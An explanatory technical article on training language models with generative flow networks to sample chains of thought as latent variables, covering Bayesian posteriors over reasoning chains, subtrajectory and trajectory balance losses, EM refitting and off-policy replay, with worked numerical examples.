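# Training language models with GFlowNets to sample chains of thought as latent variables

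## Background: chains of thought, hidden causes and sampling by reward

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Before answering a hard question, it often writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) proposed treating that chain as a hidden cause, an unrecorded step between a question and its answer that can be inferred from both, roughly as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. To infer these chains, they trained a language model with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method first used to propose molecules.

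### Writing from left to right

Most language models are autoregressive. They work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary given the tokens before it. A program draws one token from that distribution and appends it, and the model computes the next distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

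where $N$ is the number of tokens, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $w_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

Continuing a text therefore takes little computation, but filling a gap in one is much harder. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a sentence is missing between "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." The sentence "She ate a mouse" fits well, and the model can easily score it, or any other candidate, by computing the probability of the three sentences together. Writing the missing sentence token by token is harder because choosing even the first token correctly requires knowing how probable the fixed ending is after each choice, taking into account everything that could still come in between. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token gap has about $10^{47}$ possible fillings. Finding the single most probable one with a left-to-right model takes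 time exponential in the length of the gap, according to *Meet in the Middle* (2023), a paper on pre-training language models in both directions.

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) worked around this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* by cutting training documents into three pieces at random and moving the middle piece to the end, so that an ordinary left-to-right model was given the beginning and the ending before it had to predict the middle. They trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture of rearranged and normal documents, and the models learned to fill gaps without getting worse at ordinary prediction. But this method requires documents that contain the middles. A list of exam questions and answers usually doesn't include the working, so a model has to learn to produce it without examples to copy.

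Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. One of their problems asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved example in its prompt gave only the answer. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With just eight such examples in its prompt, PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, reached the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems.

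The chain's content and position both seemed to matter. Replacing the chain with a row of dots as long as the required equation, or writing it after the answer, gave about the same accuracy as using no chain. Correct answers did not always come from correct reasoning. Among 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model, Wei and colleagues found two whose chains had reached the answer by coincidence.

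Like the cat's meal, a chain of thought (Z) comes between a given beginning, the question (X), and a given ending, the answer (Y). Finding Z from X and Y therefore means filling the gap between them.

### Inferring a hidden cause

Statisticians call a variable latent when they don't observe it but infer it because it helps explain the data. Suppose a flatmate comes home with wet hair. She may have been caught in the rain, gone swimming, or done neither. The wet hair is the observation, and its cause is the latent variable.

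Each possible cause has a prior, which is how probable it was before anyone saw the hair, and a likelihood, which is how probable wet hair would be if that were the cause. (She owns an umbrella, so rain does not always wet her.) Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over all causes. The result is the posterior, the probability of each cause once the evidence is in. With some invented numbers:

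| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of wet hair | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in the rain | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.49 |
| Went swimming | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.44 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.07 |

The same terms apply to chains of thought. The prior is the probability that a language model assigns to a chain given only the question. The likelihood is the probability of the answer given the question and the chain. A chain has a high posterior probability if it is a natural continuation of the question and also makes the answer likely. A fixed language model, called the scoring model and written p_LM, provides both the prior and the likelihood.

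The division step does not carry over to chains of thought. The products in the table are quick to add up, and their total is 0.204. For chains, the sum runs over every string that could stand between the question and the answer, so nobody can compute it, even though the product for any single chain is easy to compute.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a long-established statistical method, draws samples without computing the total. It starts from some candidate, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that compares the products for the current and proposed candidates. In the long run, each candidate appears in proportion to its posterior probability. However, this can take a very large number of steps, and the procedure has to start over for each new question.

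Amortized inference does much of the work of inference during training. A network trained once on many inputs can then sample directly from the posterior for a new input. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (2023), Bengio and Hu compare this to a scientist who practises problem-solving through two decades of schooling and can then answer hard questions in her area quickly. Inference without amortization is like skipping school and working out every answer from scratch. However, sharing one network across inputs adds error compared with carrying out inference for a single case, which Polson, Sokolov and Soyer describe as an "amortization gap" in *Everything Is Prediction* (2026).

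### Sampling in proportion to a reward

A GFlowNet is an amortized sampler that builds an object in steps. Its training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward, a non-negative score. These scores need not sum to one, and the fourth column of the table could serve as the reward unchanged. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would then output rain 49 times in 100, swimming 44 times and neither 7 times, without being given the column's total. In a tutorial on the method, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) state the general rule that when the reward is a prior times a likelihood, the network learns to sample from the posterior.

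The name GFlowNet comes from an analogy with flowing water, which Yoshua Bengio described in a March 2022 blog post, *Generative Flow Networks*. Water enters at one source and runs through branching channels. Each junction represents a partly built object and each outlet a finished one, and the amount of water leaving an outlet equals that object's reward. If inflow matches outflow at every junction, a walker who picks each channel in proportion to the water in it reaches each outlet with probability proportional to its reward. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues proved this in the 2021 paper that introduced the method, *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*.

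Different paths through a GFlowNet can lead to the same molecule, because a chemist can assemble it in many orders. A sampler that ignored this would produce a molecule with ten assembly orders ten times as often as an equally good molecule with only one. Text generated left to right doesn't have this problem, because exactly one path leads to each string.

The original motive for sampling in proportion to reward was drug discovery. A laboratory can test a large batch of candidates in one round, but a score that is quick to compute, such as a simulation of how well a molecule binds to a protein, only approximates what the molecule would do in a patient. If the batch consists of near-copies of the top scorer and its score is misleading, the whole round may be wasted. In the original GFlowNet paper's main experiment, a program assembled small molecules from building blocks, and the reward was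 a neural network's prediction of binding to one protein. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct molecular scaffolds with a reward above 8, on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 10, while an MCMC method found fewer than 100.

The GFlowNet's best thousand molecules were also less alike, with a mean pairwise similarity of 0.44, against 0.59 for MCMC and 0.62 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. These results are about matching a score; nobody synthesized the molecules, and the team did not claim to have found drugs. Later that year, Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) extended the theory in *GFlowNet Foundations*. They described the gain over MCMC as doing MCMC's computationally heavy work in a single trained generative pass.

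PPO produced more similar molecules because, unlike a GFlowNet, it is trained to maximize expected reward, as is standard in reinforcement learning. The surest way to do that is to produce the highest-scoring object every time. In the wet hair example, a maximizer would always output rain and never swimming, even though swimming is almost as probable. Raising the reward to a higher power before training brings a GFlowNet closer to maximization by making it concentrate on the highest-scoring objects.

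Hu and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a trivial task. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and its numbers were far from uniform. PPO training with an equal reward for every valid integer taught the model to write valid integers, but the distribution stayed heavily skewed because equal rewards don't favor shifting probability from one valid integer to another. GFlowNet training almost removed the skew. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 3.37 for the original model to about 0.0001.

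Hu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a list of uniformly random numbers could give the same result here. There is no comparable list of samples for chains of thought, only a way to score each chain. The sampler, written q, is the network that learns to write chains from those scores.

### One sentence, two readings

Hu and colleagues also give an example from a task in which a model classifies sentences from reviews as subjective or objective. X is "A deeply moving storyline." and Y is the answer "Subjective". A possible chain between them is "This review expresses personal feelings."

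That sentence could be a hypothesis, meaning a statement that can be true or false and that someone proposes to explain an observation. Here it would be a claim about the review that explains the label. The sentence could also be an utterance, meaning text regarded as something a writer or speaker would produce in a context, such as between a quotation from a review and a verdict on it.

*A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2010) treats the probability of a hypothesis as a degree of belief, where 0 means roughly that the hypothesis is completely false and 1 that it is completely true. A language model assigns probability to a string of tokens instead, so a true sentence can have a low probability. "The review is four words long" is certainly true of this review, but hardly anyone would write it there. Rewriting the original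 sentence in stilted legal English would also make the string much less probable, though the sentence would be just as true.

Prior, likelihood and posterior are terms for reasoning about hypotheses, but Hu and colleagues use them for probabilities of text. This leaves open whether a chain sampled by the trained network is a hypothesis about why the answer holds or just text that would plausibly come before it.

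### From molecules to thoughts

The developers of GFlowNets were thinking about explanations well before anyone applied the method to a language model. In his 2022 blog post, Bengio listed molecular graphs, causal graphs and explanations for a scene among the things a GFlowNet could build, and added that "the real inspiration" was thoughts in the mind. That year's tutorial, by Bengio, Malkin and Jain, describes the construction steps as internal actions that make "things like thoughts or plans or explanations". It draws on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which possible contents compete at each moment to become the next thought. They suggested that if each such step is partly random, something like a GFlowNet could learn the policy that selects the sequence. This was a conjecture about brains, and they offered no experiment to support it.

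Bengio and Hu turned to language models in March 2023. They argued that reasoning needs a model of the world and an inference machine that finds answers consistent with it, and that the two can require networks of very different sizes. A small world model can capture the few rules of Go, but playing like a champion takes a very large network. They called the use of one network for both jobs an Achilles' heel of current language models. They wanted to separate the two in the long term, but in the short term they suggested getting existing language models to generate an "inner voice", a latent variable that partly explains the words before or after it.

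Two months later, in *AI Scientists*, Bengio described a network that would sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability given the data. Each theory would generally include explanations for the individual observations, and he identified those explanations with latent variables. This proposal is a forerunner of the Scientist AI design, in which one component proposes explanations and another judges whether they are true.

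Later in 2023, Hu, Bengio and their colleagues published experiments that followed the short-term suggestion, with the chain of thought as the inner voice. They initialized the sampler from a pretrained language model and computed the reward with that same model. This is convenient because a pretrained model already holds a great deal of knowledge, so nobody has to build a world model first. But the knowledge and the inference then came from one network, the arrangement Bengio and Hu had criticized that spring.

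## The chain as a latent variable: what is inferred, and from what

A language model can reach the same answer through many different chains. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is therefore a sum over all of them, which Hu and colleagues write as

$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{Z} p_{LM}(Z \mid X)\, p_{LM}(Y \mid XZ).$$

Adjacent letters, as in XZ, denote concatenated texts. Each term in the sum is one chain's prior times its likelihood, so a chain adds little if the model would rarely write it or if the answer remains improbable after it.

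This sum generally differs from the probability that the model assigns to Y when it answers without a chain. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the two. According to Hu and colleagues, adding the chain helps when the answer is hard to model directly but the chain, and the answer given the chain, are both easier to model.

Dividing one term by the whole sum gives the posterior over chains:

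$$p_{LM}(Z \mid X, Y) = \frac{p_{LM}(XZY)}{\sum_{Z'} p_{LM}(XZ'Y)}.$$

The probability of the question appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The numerator alone, which is the probability of the question, chain and answer as one continuous text, can serve as the reward.

As with the missing sentence about the cat, a finished chain is easy to score, but a sampler writing from left to right has to allow for the answer from the first token, $z_1$, onward. By Bayes' rule, the right probability for that token is

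$$p(z_1 \mid X, Y) = p_{LM}(z_1 \mid X) \cdot \frac{p(Y \mid X z_1)}{p(Y \mid X)}.$$

The first factor is the model's ordinary next-token probability. The second measures how much starting with $z_1$ raises or lowers the chance of arriving at Y. Its numerator sums over every chain that begins with $z_1$, and the sampler would need to compute such a sum for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

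One could instead sample chains from the question alone and keep those that end in the right answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) points out that this takes an average of $1/p(Y \mid X)$ attempts per success. If the model gets a question right one time in a thousand, each usable chain takes about a thousand attempts.

### Four chains for one question

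In the earlier cafeteria problem, the cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6, so the answer is 9. This example assumes that only four chains exist, and the priors and likelihoods below are invented.

| Chain | Prior | Likelihood of "9" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 23 apples and 6 more." | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| "23 − 20 leaves 3, then 6 more." | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.49 |
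| "Down 20 and up 6 is down 14." | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.25 |
| "The answer is 9." | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.365, which is $p(Y \mid X)$ in this small world.

If a program had to pick one chain, its choice would depend on what it maximized. The first chain has the highest prior, but it leaves out the apples that the cafeteria used. The fourth has the highest likelihood because it states the answer, though it shows no working. The second has the highest joint probability, which is the prior times the likelihood. It also has the highest posterior, because the posterior is the joint probability divided by a total that is the same for every chain.

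A posterior sampler writes the second chain about half the time and the third about a quarter of the time. The third is equally valid, but the model gives it a lower prior probability. "The answer is 9." has a high likelihood but a low prior, so it makes up only 12% of samples. The first chain usually leads to a wrong answer, but its prior is high enough that it still makes up about one sample in seven. Even a perfect sampler can therefore produce poor reasoning.

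Phan and colleagues use a stricter likelihood. Their chain includes its own final answer, and the likelihood is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They argue that a good chain should leave no doubt about the answer. If the last three chains scored 1 and the first scored 0, the posteriors would be 0, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This is the prior restricted to chains that reach the correct answer and rescaled to sum to 1, so those chains are weighted only by how likely the model is to write them.

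### With the answer and without it

Hu and colleagues train two kinds of sampler, which take different inputs. To fill gaps in stories, the sampler $q(Z \mid X, Y)$ receives the beginning $X$ and the ending $Y$ in its prompt and writes the missing sentence $Z$. The user already has the ending and wants only the missing sentence.

The answer to a new question is unknown, so for movie reviews and arithmetic, Hu and colleagues train a network $q(Z \mid X)$ that reads only the question. The network starts as a copy of the scoring model. During training, they use the correct answer to compute the reward $p_{LM}(XZY)$ of each chain, so the answer influences the network only through its weights. For a new question, the network writes a chain and the scoring model continues from that chain to an answer.

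They justify leaving Y out of the input by restricting this design to tasks where each question has a single correct answer. If 9 is the only correct answer to the apple problem, the question alone determines the correct posterior, and a network that reads only the question could in principle reproduce it. To do so, the network has to recognize which chains would lead to an answer it hasn't been given, which is much of the work of solving the problem.

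The scoring model can compute the reward of a chain that $q(Z \mid X, Y)$ samples for a new pair, because the question and answer are both known. It can't do this for a chain that $q(Z \mid X)$ samples for a new question, because the correct answer isn't available. This second sampler extrapolates from the posteriors of the training questions, so how closely it approximates the posterior for a new question depends on how well the network generalizes.

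Some later designs keep both samplers. Zhou and colleagues alternate between training a network that receives the question with a correct answer as a hint and another that receives only the question. The hinted network learns from chains that the question-only network generated, with more weight on chains that often lead to a correct answer. The question-only network then learns from the hinted network's chains. Phan and colleagues may prompt a model with the answer to get a starting chain for each training question, but they sample all later proposals from the question alone.

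### Chains as parameters

For prediction, Hu and colleagues describe the chains from $q(Z \mid X)$ as sampled "parameters" that transform X into Y. A parameter in the usual sense is a number that fixes what a function does, like the slope of a line. The scoring model's weights are fixed, but its answer to the apple problem depends heavily on which chain it has just read, so the chain works somewhat like a setting. A Bayesian statistician who is unsure of a slope averages the predictions of many lines, weighting each by its posterior probability. The counterpart for chains is

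$$q(Y \mid X) = \sum_{Z} q(Z \mid X)\, p_{LM}(Y \mid XZ).$$

In practice, this means drawing several chains and using the scoring model to produce an answer after each one. For the movie reviews, Hu and colleagues drew ten chains per review and took a majority vote of the answers.

In the apple problem, the source of the chains can change which answer wins a vote. Suppose that after the first chain the model answers 29 whenever it doesn't answer 9. If the chains come from the prior, 29 has probability 0.45 and 9 has 0.365, so a vote over many chains will favor 29. If they come from the posterior, 9 has probability 0.57 and 29 has 0.12, so the vote will favor 9. The posterior figures assume the most favorable case, a perfectly trained sampler and a question whose answer was used in training.

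Self-consistency, an earlier technique, samples chains from an ordinary prompted model and takes the most common answer. Phan and colleagues interpret this as estimating the most probable answer under $p(Y \mid X)$, with chains sampled from the prior. GFlowNet training keeps the averaging over chains but changes the distribution they are sampled from.

The comparison with parameters holds only in part. In a regression, one unknown slope applies to every data point, so past observations inform the next prediction. A chain belongs to a single question. If a new question has no observed answer, there is nothing to update on, so the posterior under the scoring model is the prior $p_{LM}(Z \mid X)$. The trained sampler differs from that prior because training on other questions changed its weights. It is therefore closer to a revised prior, learned from the posteriors of past questions, than to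 a posterior for the new question. Averaging over its chains accounts for uncertainty about which line of reasoning to follow, but not about whether training produced the right weights.

### When the question leaves the answer open

The network $q(Z \mid X)$ reads only X, but its reward depends on Y. If the training data pair the same X, such as "The cat was hungry", with different endings Y, there is no single posterior for the network to learn. Conditional GFlowNets usually avoid this problem by taking the variable on which the reward depends as an extra input. Bengio and colleagues use this method, as do Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023) in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models*.

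Hu and colleagues avoid the problem in their story task by including the ending, and they do not work out what $q(Z \mid X)$ would converge to without it. The derivation below is not theirs, but it follows from the kind of loss they use. GFlowNet losses are squared log-ratios. In the simplest form, training pushes $\log q(Z \mid X)$ toward the logarithm of the chain's reward, up to a constant $c$ shared by all chains for the same question.

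The derivation needs four assumptions:

- The network is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss, and training gets it there.
- Each answer Y accompanies the question X in a fixed proportion $w(Y)$.
- The choice of chains to train on does not depend on which answer currently accompanies the question.
- Every reward is greater than zero.

The third is the least reliable because Hu and colleagues reuse stored chains during training, and a store that favors chains with high rewards can tie particular chains to particular answers.

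Write $R_Y(Z)$ for the reward of chain Z when the answer is Y. The expected loss for one chain is

$$\sum_{Y} w(Y)\,\bigl[\log q(Z \mid X) + c - \log R_Y(Z)\bigr]^2 .$$

A squared error is smallest at the mean, so the best value of $\log q(Z \mid X) + c$ is the weighted average of the log rewards. Each reward equals the posterior for that answer times a factor that is the same for all chains, and the constant absorbs that factor. Taking exponentials gives

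$$q^*(Z \mid X) \propto \prod_{Y} p_{LM}(Z \mid X, Y)^{w(Y)} .$$

This is a weighted geometric average of the posteriors, rescaled to sum to one. It follows from a general result in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023). When the reward of an object is random, a GFlowNet with enough capacity and computation learns to sample in proportion to $\exp(\mathbb{E}[\log R])$, the exponential of the average log reward. The result was intended for noisy environments, but here the reward is random because the answer that accompanies the question varies.

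Suppose a question has two equally frequent answers and three possible chains:

| | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior given the first answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Posterior given the second answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Arithmetic average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Geometric average, rescaled | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.15 |

The geometric average is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.1}$, about 0.283, for both A and B, and 0.1 for C. Dividing each chain's average by the total for all three, 0.666, gives the last row. The sampler produces chain C 15% of the time, even though C has a probability of only 0.10 under either answer.

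The effect grows as the posteriors for the two answers diverge. If they were (0.899, 0.001, 0.1) and (0.001, 0.899, 0.1), the arithmetic average would still give C 10%, but the geometric average would give it about 63%. A network trained this way can end up mostly writing a generic chain that is somewhat plausible whatever the answer, and too rarely writing the chains that best explain each answer.

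Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the network is trained to predict chains drawn from each posterior in turn, would produce the arithmetic average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) discusses the same two averages as ways to combine forecasts, under the names linear and logarithmic pooling, and defines the logarithmic pool with the same rescaling step.

They also correspond to the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) notes that the arithmetic average minimizes the mean divergence from the individual distributions to the combined one, while the geometric average minimizes the mean divergence in the opposite direction. An identity in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) gives the value of this second minimum. In the table's example, the mean divergence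 from the sampler to the two posteriors cannot fall below $-\log 0.666$, about 0.41. The squared loss also has a minimum above zero here, so a loss that stops falling doesn't necessarily mean training has failed.

The arithmetic average has a plain interpretation: pick one of the answers at random, then sample a chain that explains it. It also has an awkward property. If the answers occur in the data exactly as often as the scoring model expects, averaging the posteriors gives

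$$\sum_{Y} p(Y \mid X)\, p_{LM}(Z \mid X, Y) = p_{LM}(Z \mid X),$$

which is the prior. All that training would leave the sampler where it began.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the compromise when the answers are only different ways of writing the correct one, such as "9" and "nine". They define a set of acceptable answers and add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The target is then one posterior, given that the answer is correct in any wording. Adding probabilities doesn't help when the answers differ in meaning and each needs its own explanation. Having one label per question doesn't fully protect the sampler either, because two questions that the network can't tell apart affect it in the same way as one question with two answers.

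### Refitting the model to its chains

So far the scoring model has stayed fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the knowledge in the language model, and in their conference slides they list the assumption that this model is a "good" world model as one of the method's limitations. Expectation-maximization (EM) can relax that assumption. The E-step samples chains from the posterior under the current scoring model. The M-step adjusts that model's weights to make the text XZY more probable for those chains, and both steps are then repeated with the new model.

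The purpose is to raise $p(Y \mid X)$ on the training pairs, which the sum over chains makes difficult to do directly. Phan and colleagues show why sampled chains are enough. When the chain determines the answer, the gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer is

$$\nabla \log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{Z} p(Z \mid X, Y)\, \nabla \log p(Z \mid X).$$

The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The equation means that we can raise the probability of the right answer by sampling chains given the question and that answer, then training the model to write those chains from the question alone. If the model must also produce the answer after the chain, the equation has a second term that trains it to do so.

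The GFlowNet-EM paper combined GFlowNets with expectation-maximization (EM) before Hu and colleagues applied GFlowNets to chains of thought. In one experiment, the latent variable was a sentence's parse tree, the branching diagram of its grammar. Updating the model after every batch caused a difficulty because the model supplies the reward, so each M-step changes the distribution that the sampler is trained to match. Hu, Malkin and colleagues therefore updated the model only when a running average of the sampler's loss had dropped below a threshold.

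Hu and colleagues ran a single round of EM with chains of thought, on the movie reviews. After GFlowNet training, they fine-tuned the model on sampled chains, which raised accuracy with 10 or 50 labeled reviews but lowered it with 20.

The equations do not require Z to be readable. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) applies a similar alternation to chains made of reserved tokens, which the model had not been trained on, instead of words. The procedure proposes a chain with the help of a written solution, updates the model on it, and later trains the model to propose chains from the question alone.

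Repeating the two steps can also change which chains dominate. In an idealized version of the example with the four apple chains, each M-step turns the current posterior into the next prior and leaves the likelihoods unchanged, so each round multiplies every chain's weight by its likelihood again. By the fifth round, "The answer is 9." has become the most common chain, at 46%, and by the tenth it accounts for more than 85%. This follows from the objective because, with fixed likelihoods, $p(Y \mid X)$ is highest when all the weight is on the chain with the highest likelihood.

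A real network shares its weights across questions and can't set each prior freely, so the drift would be slower and might never get that far. Under Phan and colleagues' all-or-nothing likelihood, the idealized process stops after one round, because every surviving chain has a likelihood of 1 and multiplying by 1 doesn't change their proportions.

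## The training objective: making chains appear in proportion to their reward

A perfectly trained sampler writes each chain with probability $R(Z)/C$, where $C$ is the total reward of all chains. Nobody can compute $C$ for text, so training can't push the sampler directly toward each chain's correct probability. But $C$ cancels when you compare two chains, so a chain with three times the reward of another should appear three times as often. Hu and colleagues use a loss that applies this ratio rule to a chain and its own shorter beginnings.

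### Deriving the loss

In the water analogy, every unfinished text, or prefix, is a junction. Its flow $F$ is the total reward of all finished chains that start with it. For a step from a junction $s$ to the next junction $s'$, a balanced GFlowNet satisfies

$$F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s').$$

The forward probability $P_F$ is the sampler's chance of stepping from $s$ to $s'$. The backward probability $P_B$ is the fraction of the flow at $s'$ that arrived from $s$. In text, the prefix "23 − 20 leaves" can only come from "23 − 20". Prefixes form a tree where each has one parent, so $P_B$ is always 1 and drops out of the objective.

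Applying the equation token by token, from a prefix of $i$ tokens to a longer one of $j$ tokens, gives

$$F(z_{1:i}) \prod_{k=i+1}^{j} q(z_k \mid z_{1:k-1}) = F(z_{1:j}),$$

where $z_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ tokens and the sampler $q$ supplies the forward probabilities. (The sampler also reads the question, which the notation leaves out.)

The flows are still unknown. Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, introduced this way of training on parts of a path, called subtrajectory balance, and they trained a network to estimate the flows. Hu and colleagues don't need that network, because a chain may end after any token. Write $\top$ for the decision to stop. The flow that leaves a prefix by stopping must equal the reward of the chain that ends there, so

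$$F(z_{1:i})\,q(\top \mid z_{1:i}) = R(z_{1:i}\top) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(z_{1:i}) = \frac{R(z_{1:i}\top)}{q(\top \mid z_{1:i})}.$$

Substituting this for both flows and dividing one side by the other leaves a ratio that equals 1 when the sampler is balanced. The loss is the squared logarithm of that ratio, summed over every pair of prefixes in a chain of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = \sum_{0 \le i < j \le n} \left[ \log \left( \frac{q(z_{i+1:j}\top \mid z_{1:i})}{q(\top \mid z_{1:i})} \cdot \frac{R(z_{1:i}\top)}{R(z_{1:j}\top)} \right) \right]^2 .$$

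In the first fraction, the numerator is the probability of continuing from $i$ to $j$ and stopping there, and the denominator is the probability of stopping at $i$. The two rewards determine the correct odds between these choices. If the sampler continues too often, the logarithm is positive and training makes stopping at $i$ more likely. If it stops too often, the logarithm is negative and training makes stopping at $i$ less likely. Because of the logarithm, the loss is the same whether the odds are three times too high or three times too low.

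If the loss is zero for every chain and we take the empty text as the shorter prefix, the ratio of $q(Z)$ to the probability of writing nothing equals the ratio of $Z$'s reward to the empty text's reward. Every chain's probability is therefore its reward times the same constant, which is the goal of training.

The loss also needs a reward for each prefix, as though the chain had ended there. With $R(Z) = p_{LM}(XZY)$, this means computing how probable the answer would be if it came right after the first token, the second, and so on. In the apple problem, "9" presumably becomes more likely once the prefix contains "leaves 3". Each chain therefore provides a training signal about which of its parts helped, as well as a score for the whole.

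### The smallest case

Suppose a sampler can stop at once, for a reward of 1, or write one particular token and then stop, for a reward of 3. The only pair of prefixes is the empty text and the single token. The sampler must stop after writing the token, so its probability of stopping there is 1.

A sampler that stops at once with probability 1/4 has the rewards in the right proportion, and its loss is zero:

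$$\log \frac{1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1}{3 \times \tfrac{1}{4}} = \log 1 = 0.$$

A sampler that chooses evenly between the two has

$$\log \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx -1.10,$$

which gives a loss of about 1.21. Half of its flow leaves at the start, where the reward is 1, so the total flow at the start must be 2. That leaves only 1 unit to continue to an outlet that requires 3. Gradient descent raises the odds of writing the token until they reach 3 to 1.

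### Trajectory balance and the unknown total

A simpler loss looks only at finished chains. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed it because earlier GFlowNet losses compared only neighboring states, and information about the reward spread slowly back through long sequences. For text, their loss reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}_{TB}(Z) = \bigl[\log C_\theta + \log q(Z) - \log R(Z)\bigr]^2,$$

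where $C_\theta$ is a trainable estimate of the total reward. This is the squared log-ratio from the earlier derivation about questions with several answers, with $c = \log C_\theta$.

In the one-token example, the correct total is 4. If the sampler still chooses evenly, the total that would give zero loss is 2 for stopping and 6 for writing the token. The best single estimate is their geometric mean, about 3.46. Both outcomes then have a loss of about 0.30, but the values being squared have opposite signs, so training lowers the probability of stopping and raises that of writing the token. As the sampler improves, the two zero-loss totals converge on 4.

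For chains of thought, each question and answer has its own total, $\sum_Z p_{LM}(XZY)$, so one learned constant can't fit every pair. A network that predicted the total for any new pair would have to estimate the sum that made the problem intractable. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), a later method for training language models, replaces the learned constant with an estimate from the current batch. It samples several chains for one question, computes $\log R(Z) - \log q(Z)$ for each, and uses the average as $\log C$. Hu and colleagues' loss doesn't contain the total, because dividing one prefix's flow by another's cancels it.

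The two losses also differ in how noisy they are. If a 25-token chain gets an unexpectedly low reward, trajectory balance produces one error for the whole chain, without showing which token caused it. Comparing only neighboring prefixes locates the error but relies on flow estimates that may be wrong. Madan and colleagues therefore combine stretches of all lengths, weighting a stretch of $j - i$ tokens by $\lambda^{j-i}$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, only neighboring prefixes count, and as it grows without limit, only the whole sequence does. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, so all stretches count equally.

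A 25-token chain, the longest allowed in the story task, has 325 pairs of prefixes. Madan and colleagues point out that one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough for all of them, apart from some simple arithmetic.

### Learning from chains the sampler didn't write

A balanced sampler has zero loss on every chain, so the training chains can come from any source that gives every chain some chance of appearing, without changing the target. Reinforcement learning researchers call training on another source's samples off-policy. Ordinary policy gradient methods, such as PPO, estimate an average over the model's current outputs. To reuse old outputs, they have to reweight them by how much more or less likely they have become, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the variance of these weights for whole texts grows exponentially with length.

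Hu and colleagues fill each training batch from three sources: the current sampler, a tempered copy of it, and a replay buffer of stored chains. Tempering flattens or sharpens the sampler's token probabilities, and in the story task the temperature ranged from 0.5 (sharper) to 2 (flatter). They start the buffer with ready-made chains: missing sentences from the story dataset and 50 worked solutions for arithmetic. The loss makes a ready-made chain less likely if the sampler already writes it more often than its reward warrants, whereas supervised fine-tuning would simply train the sampler to imitate it.

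The apple problem shows why chains from outside the sampler's own samples matter. Suppose the sampler writes "23 − 20 leaves 3, then 6 more." 80% of the time, "The answer is 9." the other 20%, and almost never anything else. These frequencies match the ratio of the two rewards, 0.180 to 0.045, so the trajectory balance loss can be almost zero on both chains if the learned total is 0.225 instead of the true 0.365. Training then looks complete on the sampler's own samples, even though the equally valid "Down 20 and up 6 is down 14." is missing. If the sampler writes that chain once in a million attempts, its own samples will hardly ever reveal the mistake, but one stored copy in the replay buffer would have a loss of about 166.

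The guarantee is therefore only as good as the search for chains, because a low training loss means only that the sampler has balanced the chains it has seen. Hu and colleagues list exploration as an open problem in both the paper and their conference slides.

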